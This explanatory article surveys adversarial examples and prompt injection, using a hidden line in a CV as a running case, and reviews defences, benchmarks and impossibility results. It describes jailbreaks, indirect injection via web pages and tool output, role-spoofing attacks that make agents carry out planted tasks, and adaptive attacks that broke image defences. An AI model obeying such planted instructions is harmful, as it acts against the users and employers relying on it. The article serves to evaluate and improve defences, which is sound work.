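# Adversarial inputs to language and vision models, and how to judge the defences against them

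## Adversarial inputs, prompt injection and what a patch is

An adversarial input is text, an image or other content crafted to make an AI model behave against the intent of its developer or user. In some of the best-known cases, a change too slight for a person to notice can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph. The problem now extends to language models, which power chatbots and AI assistants, because companies use them to process email, web pages and documents from strangers.

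*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, introduces prompt injection with a simple example from recruitment. A company uses a language model to check each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate adds a line of hidden text, such as white type on a white page, asking the system to approve them. A recruiter who opens the file sees an ordinary CV, but the software that extracts the text for the model also picks up the hidden line, and the model may act on it as though the recruiter had written it.

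### From a prompt to the next token

In the technical sense, a language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook, break the process into steps. The application first assembles a single text, the prompt. It begins with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the user's message follows. The program cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. A neural network then processes the lists and produces a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

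p(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has four words. The scores for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program selects one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps until it selects a special token that ends the answer.

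A program that always chose the most likely token would give the same answer to the same prompt every time. But most applications pick each token at random, weighted by its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. The probability of "all" in the example rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. This randomness makes defences harder to test, because the same attack, word for word, can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

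Early models that had only learned to continue text often answered a request with another request of the same kind. Developers therefore train models further on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. The models learn a general tendency to follow instructions, including ones that were not in the training set. The hidden line in the CV exploits this tendency. It sits in the same text as the recruiter's request and can make a favourable verdict more likely.

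An agent is a language model that can act through tools such as a browser, email or a code editor. The model's underlying computation is the same as it is without tools. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the developer adds a set of actions to what the model can generate. Ordinary software then carries out the action the model produces and adds the result to the prompt as text. A line planted in the prompt can therefore change what an agent does as well as what it writes. For example, it could lead a recruiting agent with calendar access to book an interview.

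### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and assigns it one label from a fixed set, such as "school bus" or "ostrich". The last step is often a softmax, which gives each label a probability, and the classifier outputs the most probable label.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" for an image changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Given an image x, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they framed the problem as finding the smallest change r for which f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of the changed image still in the permitted range. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see but caused an error. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The average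 distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Adversarial changes harm a classifier's accuracy far more than random noise does. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so strong that a person could hardly read the result, and a classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines these perturbations as "small but intentionally worst-case" and reports that the model often gives its wrong answer with high confidence. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary or noisy pictures is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy when someone is searching for its errors.

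Here the attacker controls the picture and targets whoever relies on the model's label for it. Szegedy and colleagues already tried adding adversarial examples to the training data, the first of many defences for image models.

### Who attacks whom

With language models the attacker may be the user, or someone the user has never heard of, and the vocabulary partly follows that difference.

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce something its developer forbids. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, many users reported that they could get round its restrictions, typically by setting up a fictional situation in which the restrictions did not apply (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023, *Not what you've signed up for*). In recruitment, the jailbreaker would be a member of the hiring staff who gets the screening tool to write something its developer forbids.

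Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model reads, so that it follows them as if they came from its user or developer. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name on 12 September 2022 for examples that Riley Goodside had published the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to output something else, and the model followed that instruction, even when the request warned that the text might contain such tricks.

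That is direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types into the application and works against the people who built it. Within days, users did this publicly to a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which replied automatically to posts about remote work. They got it to issue absurd political threats, and one exchange revealed its instructions. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, and Greshake and colleagues use "prompt injection" for both, but it is useful to distinguish them by aim. A jailbreak targets the limits on what a model may produce, while a direct injection replaces the task that the application's developer set.

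In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that a model is likely to retrieve, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, without interacting with the system directly. Greshake and colleagues introduced the term in February 2023, and built one example with the instructions inside an image. The victim is usually an innocent user. In one of their demonstrations, Microsoft's Bing chatbot read the page a user had open, and instructions on it that the user could not see influenced the chatbot's behaviour. They also pointed out that an assistant that can read and send email could spread an injected message to other people's assistants, like a computer worm.

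The CV belongs in this category because the applicant has no account on the recruiting system and cannot see its prompt, but writes a document that the system will process. The employer is the direct target, and the other candidates lose places in the ranking. Some applicants may have attacked the system unknowingly by using templates that already contained hidden text, according to Tianlong Chen, who studied the practice (Kingery, 2026, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*).

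Readers will meet other names for the same things. The US standards institute NIST published a taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). According to the OECD's summary, it covers "evasion" attacks on predictive AI, which include adversarial examples. For generative AI, it covers direct and indirect prompt injection and treats misuse separately.

### How often applicants try it, and whether it works

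The CV case also happens in practice. The New York Times' *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) describes a British recruiter who noticed white text at the bottom of a CV and rang the applicant about it. The 23-year-old applicant had got the idea from TikTok and saw nothing wrong with it, but he did not get the job.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruiting platform hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1%, for hidden content meant to influence automated screening. Their claim that this is a lower bound is doubtful, because their manual checks put the detector's precision at 86%, which would lower the figure to about 0.9% before counting anything it missed. They also inspected 100 CVs that both of their detectors had passed and found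 no such content, but that sample is too small to rule out hidden content in 1% or 2% of the CVs passed.

In over 90% of the flagged CVs, applicants had hidden extra skills, job requirements or invented experience, with no instruction to the model. Some of these files date from 2019, before language models were common in hiring, when applicants used the same trick to fool keyword searches. Prompt injection in the strict sense, an instruction hidden in the text, accounts for 9.5% of the flagged files in one of the two datasets and 4.3% in the other, or roughly 140 CVs (one in 1,400).

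Zhang and colleagues did not test whether any of this changed a hiring decision, and Kingery says a person makes the final screening decision at hireEZ. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on models in a controlled experiment, reported in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. They had two models rank ten synthetic CVs for an IT support job, all with the same experience, and added a sentence to one CV. An instruction to favour that candidate improved its rank in 85.4% of rounds with DeepSeek-V3.2, by about four places on average, and in 59.7% with GPT-4o-mini, by about two. A sentence of plain praise improved the rank about as often with DeepSeek-V3.2 (86.2%) but rarely with GPT-4o-mini (7.4%).

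Even when half the pool had ten years of experience and half had five, the instruction moved a five-year candidate up by 6.5 places on average with DeepSeek-V3.2. The advantage shrank as more applicants used the trick, and nearly vanished with that model once about 80% of them did, because the candidates were competing for the same ten places. Baxi and colleagues tested one job description and two models, neither among today's strongest, so the percentages will not carry over to other systems. But the experiment does show that adding one sentence, with no new qualification, can raise a candidate's ranking.

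### What a successful patch looks like

From here on, a patch means a fix aimed at a known attack or attack pattern. Vision researchers also use the word for a printed sticker that fools a camera system. Ordinary software has a long record of patches, and the most instructive part concerns SQL injection, an attack so similar to the hidden line in the CV that Willison named prompt injection after it.

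SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a website asks for a customer's name and looks up that customer's balance. A careless developer writes the first part of the query, adds whatever the visitor typed, and sends the result to the database as one string. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database executes it as part of the query. This can let a stranger read or alter the entire database.

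One response is to neutralise the characters in the input that have a special meaning in SQL. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, strongly discourages relying on this in its *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, because it depends on the particular database and cannot guarantee to stop every injection. The fix that OWASP lists first is the parameterised query. The developer writes the complete query in advance, with a placeholder for the name, and passes the visitor's text separately as the value for that placeholder. The structure of the query is fixed before the value arrives, so if a visitor types SQL, the database looks for a customer with that exact text as their name and finds no match.

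This patch doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it works equally well against injections that no one has yet invented. A reviewer can confirm that it is in place by reading the code. The patch doesn't cover the names of tables or columns, because a placeholder can only hold a value. For those names, OWASP recommends that the program accept only entries from a fixed list.

A sound fix also does nothing until developers adopt it. SQL injection became known in the 1990s and, by David C's account, peaked around 2010, when much of the web relied on databases and few sites had dealt with the risk. Better defaults made the attack rare on websites only after a decade of break-ins and data leaks. In September 2022 Willison hoped for an equivalent fix for language models, which would put the instructions in one parameter and the untrusted text in another. By April 2023 he had added a note that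 this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how current models are built.

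## Why fixing one attack leaves others open

A parameterised query is safe because the developer fixes its structure, with placeholders for the visitor's text, before that text arrives. Language models have no such placeholders. People often explain this by calling models "probabilistic", a word they use for three separate facts. Most applications pick tokens at random, so an attack that fails once may work on the next try. Developers teach a model its behaviour through examples, so nobody has specified what it will do with an input unlike those examples. Instructions and data reach the model as one stream of tokens, and nothing enforces a boundary between them.

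### Randomness is not the root cause

The randomness in a language model's output is easy to remove. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) treats the model itself as deterministic and the random choice of a token as a separate step. If the application always picks the most likely token instead, an attacker gains nothing by sending the same text again. But they can still change a few words and retry, and any wording that works once will work every time.

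Image classifiers normally give the same answer each time they receive the same picture, yet Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image they tried. Some researchers used randomness as a defence, but *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) lists a method that randomised the classifier's processing among defences that others soon broke.

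All these cases involve learned behaviour. Systems that read text from strangers have an additional weakness, which is the missing boundary between instructions and data. That weakness cannot explain attacks on image classifiers, which receive no instructions that an attacker could imitate. Nor would adding a boundary stop jailbreaks. Even if a CV-screening tool perfectly separated the recruiter's request from the CV, the recruiter could still jailbreak it, because recruiters are entitled to give it instructions.

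*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment on what image classifiers learn. The researchers slightly altered training pictures so that a classifier gave each one a wrong label, then used those wrong labels to train a new classifier. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat", for example. Yet the classifier trained only on this set did well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. The slight alterations must therefore have contained patterns that people do not notice but that correlate with the label in ordinary pictures.

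Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people don't notice. An attacker can change those patterns without changing what a person sees. A patch that stops the classifier from using one of these patterns leaves the others available. The experiment does not show that every adversarial example arises this way, or that no training method can make a classifier rely less on these patterns.

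### The case against the SQL comparison

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre once suggested that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). Two years later, in the article that supplied the CV example, David C called the comparison dangerous because it can lead security staff to expect a complete fix.

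David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, because language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Databases already make that distinction, and parameterised queries enforce it, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can try to detect injections, train models to prioritise the proper instructions, or mark which parts of a prompt are data, but these methods all add the distinction on top of the model. David C concludes that if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, its use case may be a poor one for a language model.

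According to the article, lists of forbidden phrases call for particular caution. A filter can block the best-known wording, which tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions, but an attacker can keep rephrasing it. Some attacks contain no command. In the CV experiment by Baxi and colleagues, one of the two models raised a candidate's rank about as often in response to a sentence of plain praise as to an instruction. A filter that blocked praise would also block many honest CVs.

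The NCSC's later advice concentrates on agents and on limiting the damage they can do. In 2026 it co-wrote guidance with agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance, published by the Australian agency, ASD's ACSC, recommends that organisations also consider other ways to handle repetitive tasks, which may carry less risk than an agent. The NCSC also issued its own interim advice. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, this advice covers human oversight, isolation, access controls, monitoring and the ability to halt an agent quickly. In October 2026 the NCSC added a chapter on AI to its book of open research problems.

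Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, gave the same explanation at a security conference in June 2026, saying that prompt injection remains unsolved because models process all input as a single token sequence, with no reliable way to enforce different levels of privilege (Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### A reliable marker that models do not rely on

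The prompt in a modern chat system contains a reliable record of who wrote what. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that these systems separate messages with special marker tokens, which text from a user or a web page can never contain. The token after a marker typically names the source of the message, such as the user or a tool. A network with just two layers could identify the source of any passage by looking back to the last marker.

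Training does not force a model to use the real markers to identify the source of a passage. In ordinary training conversations, short requests usually come from users and blocks of structured data usually come from tools. A model can therefore get the source right almost every time from the style of a passage, or from formatting that only resembles the real markers. These shortcuts give the same answers as the correct method on the training data, but different answers when somebody writes a web page to look like a message from the user.

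Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer the source of text from how it sounds. When they planted passages that imitated a model's own reasoning, the attacks succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models, compared with a baseline near zero. They also measured, from the model's internal state, how far it had mistaken the source. This measurement, taken before the model produced any tokens, predicted whether an attack would succeed.

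Edelman and colleagues imitated both style and formatting in a single attack, and put the resulting text in the output a tool returned to an agent. On everyday tasks with email, calendars, documents, bank accounts and heating controls, the agent carried out the planted task more than 95% of the time with every model they tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the figure was 72.5%. They let the attacker insert any text, so an application that removes or rewrites suspicious characters before the model receives them would be harder to attack.

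They then examined what happens when a developer patches one of these attacks. They took a small model trained through simplified versions of the usual stages and added training against attacks that imitate a user's style. The model learned to resist those attacks but became more susceptible to attacks that imitate formatting. A full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, also remained vulnerable to the formatting attacks after training against the stylistic ones. The new training examples ruled out relying on style, but a model could still get all of them right by relying on formatting, which is also an unreliable cue.

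### Measuring whether models separate instructions from data

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to measure the missing boundary between instructions and data. The paper treats a model as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data, and places the same short test instruction in each input in turn. If the model behaves the same way in both cases, it does not separate instructions from data at all.

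In one of their examples, the task is to judge whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative. The test instruction asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the answer, the model has followed the test instruction, because the word is very unlikely to turn up in a judgement about a product launch. The separation score is then:

separation = (cases followed as an instruction but not as data) / (all cases followed as an instruction)

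The score covers only the test instructions that the model follows when they are in their proper place. A score of 100% means that it never followed any of these when they appeared in the data. Utility, a second figure, is the share of all test instructions that the model follows in their proper place.

On 9,160 such cases, nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2% with no special measures. GPT-4 scored 20.8% and the older GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%, so a more capable model was not a safer one. Zverev and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle to do two tasks at once, while stronger ones manage both. They then tried three remedies. These are the averages for the seven models other than the two from OpenAI:

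| Remedy | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Prompts that explain which text is data | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Prompts found by automatic search | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Further training | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Further training produced high separation, but the models then followed far fewer of the instructions they were supposed to follow. GPT-4 was the exception, with a better prompt alone raising its separation to 95.3% and its utility to 96.6%. It still followed hundreds of test instructions in the data, and it had helped to write the test set, which may have given it an advantage.

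The lowest scores partly reflect the experimenters' choice to put the data where a user's message normally goes, since developers train models to respond to users. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier. The test instructions were harmless questions that no attacker had tried to disguise, so a high score today would show only that a model can keep instructions and data apart when nobody is working against it.

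### Building the boundary into the model

*ResumeShield* (2026), a study of injection in CV screening, traces researchers' attempts to create the missing boundary. Early methods reserved special markers for the developer and trained models to take instructions only from the marked part. Later ones rewarded models for ignoring injected instructions, ranked sources by privilege, and finally changed how the network represents each token. These methods require access to the model itself, which a recruiter renting one from a supplier does not have.

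*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the list of numbers that represents each data token. In an ordinary model, the word "approve" starts as the same list whether the recruiter or the applicant wrote it. ASIDE groups the numbers for data tokens into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The application decides which tokens are data, so an attacker cannot forge the label. The model learns to use the difference during ordinary training, without any attacks among the examples.

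Separation scores rose by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The average success rate of indirect injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set and from 45% to 36% on a harder one. A simple classifier could perfectly distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens at every layer of the network. Some injections therefore worked even though the information about their source was present, which means a label helps only to the extent that the model has learned to act on it.

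ASIDE's tests used fixed attacks and single exchanges. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) later tested ASIDE on agents. The agents rarely produced usable tool calls, and they completed only 10% of the tasks on one benchmark and almost none on three others.

Their own method works on attention, the step in which a network processing one token draws information from the others. A large model has thousands of attention heads, and each gives every token a weight. Shilov and colleagues multiply that weight by a learned factor:

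weight of token j ∝ exp(sⱼ) × σ(g)

Here sⱼ is the head's ordinary score for the token, and σ(g) is a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the head and on whether the tokens involved are trusted. A head that helps the model follow instructions can learn a factor near 0 for a CV, while a head that helps it understand content can still attend to the CV. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the method trains 46,080 numbers and leaves the rest unchanged.

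To test the attention factors, the researchers trained another language model to write injections against each target. The best attacks succeeded 97% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 85% of the time against the same model with SecAlign, a leading defence based on further training, and 10% of the time with the attention factors. A fixed set of attacks from the same benchmark had a 0% success rate against all three versions, so low rates on fixed attacks, including ASIDE's, should be treated as weak evidence that a defence works.

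The attention factors also preserved more of the model's ability than SecAlign did. On a difficult knowledge test with five worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B scored 56.3% unprotected, 54.8% with the attention factors and 16.1% with SecAlign.

An attacker with full access to the model's weights could still succeed. Against GPT-OSS-20B with the attention factors, such an attack reached a 50% success rate with about three times the computation it needed against the unprotected model. The factors therefore make the attack harder, but they don't rule it out as parameterised queries do for SQL injection. The method also assumes that the application knows which text is only data. That is true of a CV, but not of a colleague's document when a user tells an agent to carry out the steps in it, because the document is then supposed to direct the agent.

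### What the theorems prove

Several groups have proved that certain kinds of complete defence cannot exist. The proofs apply to a real system only if it meets their stated assumptions.

**Image classifiers.** Shafahi and colleagues use a fact about geometry. On a sphere in many dimensions, almost every point is a short distance from any region that covers half the surface. If a classifier gives a label to no more than half the space, the points with other labels cover at least half, and so nearly everything lies close to an error. For images whose n pixel values run from 0 to 1, they prove that a random picture from such a class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with probability at least

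1 − U exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U measures how tightly the pictures of that class cluster. If they were spread evenly over every possible arrangement of pixels, U would be 1, and the formula would give more than 99.9% at ε = 1, a tiny distance in a space of thousands of dimensions. But real pictures do cluster, which makes U larger. If each of 3,072 pixel values stayed within half its range, U would be 2 to the power 3,072, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, a third of the greatest possible distance between two pictures.

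Nobody knows U for real photographs, which is partly why Shafahi and colleagues call the question in their title ill-posed. The number of pixels does not settle the question either. Enlarging images of handwritten digits does not change the basic limit relative to image size, yet photographs with about as many pixel values as the enlarged digits proved far easier to attack. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes a later proof that adversarial examples are avoidable in principle if each class occupies a small enough region. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the classifier labels every input. A classifier that can answer "don't know" may avoid the theorem's conclusion, although an attacker can then alter pictures to make it give that answer.

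*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a mixture of components, one of which behaves badly. Each sentence in a prompt that is more likely to come from the bad component than from the others increases that component's share of the mixture, much as evidence shifts a probability in Bayes' theorem. If training has reduced an unwanted behaviour without eliminating it, a long enough prompt can bring it back. The proof requires that the bad component be distinguishable from the rest, and real models may not divide so neatly. It also doesn't guarantee that the prompt will fit within a particular application's limits, and it doesn't apply to a behaviour that training has removed completely.

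Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, in *LLM Censorship: A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?* (2023), argue that no filter can reliably judge the meaning of everything a capable model might write. A model that follows instructions well can write its answer in a code the filter does not recognise, or a user can collect a forbidden answer in harmless-looking pieces. Their argument does not rule out stricter limits on the form of the output. For example, a screening tool that may output only a number from 1 to 10 cannot send out a long coded message, though a prompt injection can still change the number.

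Ball and colleagues proved a more precise result using time-lock puzzles from cryptography, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. A filter much faster than the model can't tell this prompt from an innocent one. They also proved that for any model, there is another model and a standard of harm for which no efficient output filter can tell the harmful outputs from the original model's outputs.

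These results show that such models exist. Ball and colleagues accept that the one they construct for prompt filtering is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that cost over $60 million in 2016. The theorems do not give a failure rate for any filter now in use. The result on prompt filters also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and cannot inspect its internal workings, so it does not apply to a slower filter or one that reads the model's internal state.

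**Software that rewrites prompts.** Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a defence D that rewrites each prompt x before the model receives it. They give every prompt a danger score and call it safe if the score is below a threshold τ. They prove that D cannot have all three of these properties:

- It leaves safe prompts unchanged, so D(x) = x.
- It is continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites.
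- It makes every prompt safe.

The proof uses a sequence of safe prompts whose scores rise towards τ and which approach a prompt with a score of exactly τ. The defence leaves every prompt in the sequence unchanged. Because the defence is continuous, it must also leave the prompt they approach unchanged, even though that prompt's score is not below the threshold. Such a sequence exists if the space of prompts is in one piece and contains both safe and unsafe prompts. Bhatt and colleagues checked the theory with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

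The prompt that gets through is exactly at the threshold. Proving that clearly dangerous prompts also get through requires a further condition, that danger rises steeply enough near that prompt. Most importantly for a buyer, the theorem does not cover a filter that rejects some prompts, because rejection is a sudden jump. It also does not cover output filters, training, changes to the model's design or human review.

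**Models that mix instructions and data.** Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, come closest to proving the British centre's argument. Suppose that a detector must decide from the model's internal numbers alone whether a passage came from a trusted source, and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate it can achieve is

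½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0, if trusted and untrusted text produce the same numbers equally often, to 1, if they never produce the same ones. A common word starts out as the same list of numbers whoever wrote it, so at that stage TV is below 1 and some errors are unavoidable.

Later layers add context, however, and Pant and colleagues assume that the overlap persists there. Edelman and colleagues describe a simple method, looking back to the last special token, by which a network could in principle keep track of the source. The other main step in the proof is harder to avoid. An attacker can write the same content in an unlimited number of ways, and a finite set of training examples cannot guarantee that the model will treat all of them alike.

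The theorem does not apply to designs that enforce the separation, such as separate networks for trusted and untrusted text, or outside software that decides which tools may run. The factors in *Heads of Security* can approach zero but never reach it, so they do not strictly enforce the separation. Pant and colleagues rule out only perfect prevention, and say that some defences can still work much better than others.

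### How much this matters for a real system

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) treats human vision as evidence that adversarial examples are not inevitable, because people seem to classify images robustly with few errors. It suggests that classifiers may be vulnerable because a robust one exists but takes too much computation to learn. If that is right, the weakness could persist under any practical training method.

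The comparison with human recruiters is partly fair, because nobody expects them never to be misled, but an attacker can practise on a model in ways they can't practise on a person. If the model is open, they can try thousands of versions of an application in private and send only the one that worked. If many employers use the same model, that version may work on all of them.

An attack can be proved to exist and still be hard to find, and Shafahi and colleagues list this difficulty as a possible protection against adversarial examples. The threefold increase in computation that Shilov and colleagues measured is one such protection, and it may be enough when the attacker stands to gain only a job interview. Its value depends on the attacker and their resources, and better search methods can weaken it.

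Encouragingly, newer models resist many attacks far better than older ones. Shilov and colleagues describe frontier models as substantially harder to attack. An attacker they trained specifically against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 97% for the best attack on the unprotected open model.

Progress against familiar attacks does not always extend to others. Edelman and colleagues gave models office tasks that included harmful requests, and compared how often each model complied when the user made a request and when the same request was planted in a tool's output. Claude Opus 4.8 complied 34.8% of the time for the user and 22.0% for the planted text, so it gave the planted text somewhat less authority. The newer Claude Opus 5 complied 28.6% of the time for the user and 29.7% for the planted text. It complied less often with users than Opus 4.8 did, but planting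 a request in a tool's output no longer made it less likely to comply.

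## Which defences held for image models

Researchers have broken most of the defences proposed for image classifiers since 2013, often soon after publication. Two approaches have held up. Adversarial training trains the model on attacks, and randomised smoothing has the model classify many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Each protects only against changes of a specified kind and size.

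Most of the experiments use one of three collections of pictures. MNIST contains 70,000 handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

### Three rounds of broken defences

By 2017, attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors against attackers with different levels of knowledge. An attacker who knew everything about a detector could evade any of the ten. Five detectors gave no extra protection, three made the attack slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images such as digits.

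One defence added an eleventh label, "adversarial", to a classifier of the ten digits and trained it on examples. It caught 98.5% of attacks by attackers unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack method against the classifier with the new label included, every attack succeeded, with changes to the pictures only 10% larger than without the defence. Keeping a detector's weights secret did not prevent attacks either, because an attacker could train a similar detector and develop attacks against that one.

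Attackers use the gradient to work out whether raising or lowering each pixel value will increase the classifier's error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven of them, by design or by accident, made the gradient useless. Some used operations that have no gradient, some added randomness, and some ran so many steps of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. The classifier still made the same errors, but attackers could no longer find them with the usual search. Athalye and colleagues worked around the missing gradients and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Under attack, four of the seven, used alone, left the classifier with 0% accuracy.

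An attack should succeed more often as the permitted change to the picture grows, and always succeed when the change is unlimited. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it. If the results in a test report differ from this, the attack was probably poor, and a better one may succeed.

Defenders responded to the criticism by testing against adaptive attackers, who change the attack in response to the defence. The share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then broke all thirteen recent defences they tested, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a baseline model.

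The thirteen original evaluations had several common faults. Some defenders reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had the attack maximise a quantity that could rise without causing an error. Many complex defences depended on one or two components, and attacking those was enough to break the defence. Tramèr and colleagues used consistently simpler attacks than the defenders had tried, but no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. They conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

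Across the three papers, attackers broke 30 of 32 defences at least partly. The two that held were both versions of adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so 30 of 32 is not a failure rate for the whole field.

### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned Szegedy and colleagues' early defence into a precise goal:

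min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is a picture and y is its correct label. The loss L is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make, and E is the average over all pictures. For CIFAR-10, S contains every change that moves each pixel value by at most 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

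The inner maximization is an attack on the current network. It starts from a random change within S. Each step then computes the gradient, moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and trims any value that has left the permitted range. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps per picture on CIFAR-10.

The outer step, the minimum, is ordinary training on the altered pictures. The program adjusts the weights so that the network labels them correctly. It then attacks the updated network on the next batch of pictures, so the network cannot rely on memorising old attacks.

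The inner search has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network on large changes from a one-step attack, it resisted that attack but not attacks with more steps. The network also has to be large, because small ones assigned every picture the same label.

If the inner step found the worst change in S, a low loss would guarantee that no permitted attack works, but the search may not find it. Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and always ended at similar loss values. This is good evidence that gradient searches will not find a much worse change, but it does not rule out a rare exception.

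Their CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of ordinary pictures correctly and 45.8% of pictures under their strongest attack. With ordinary training, the same design reached 95.2% on ordinary pictures. Unlike the 30 defences that were broken, this one kept nearly the same accuracy under attack when other people tested it. Athalye and colleagues measured 47%, and the public leaderboard RobustBench now lists 44.04%.

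The protection is limited to S because the formula places no requirements on the network outside it. A slight rotation or a sticker on a road sign can change many pixel values by more than 8 levels. Athalye and colleagues note that training only against changes with a cap on each pixel gives limited protection against attacks whose total change is measured differently. Even with the same measure, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier dropped sharply when the changes were slightly larger than those used in training.

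### The best results and their cost

RobustBench ranks defended classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of pictures they still label correctly under attack. Clean accuracy is the share they get right when nobody interferes. Every model faces AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The leaderboard's founders also invite adaptive tests, according to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced it, so that defenders do not tune their models to the standard set. These are the CIFAR-10 figures from April 2026, for changes of up to 8 levels per pixel value:

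| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Current leader (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

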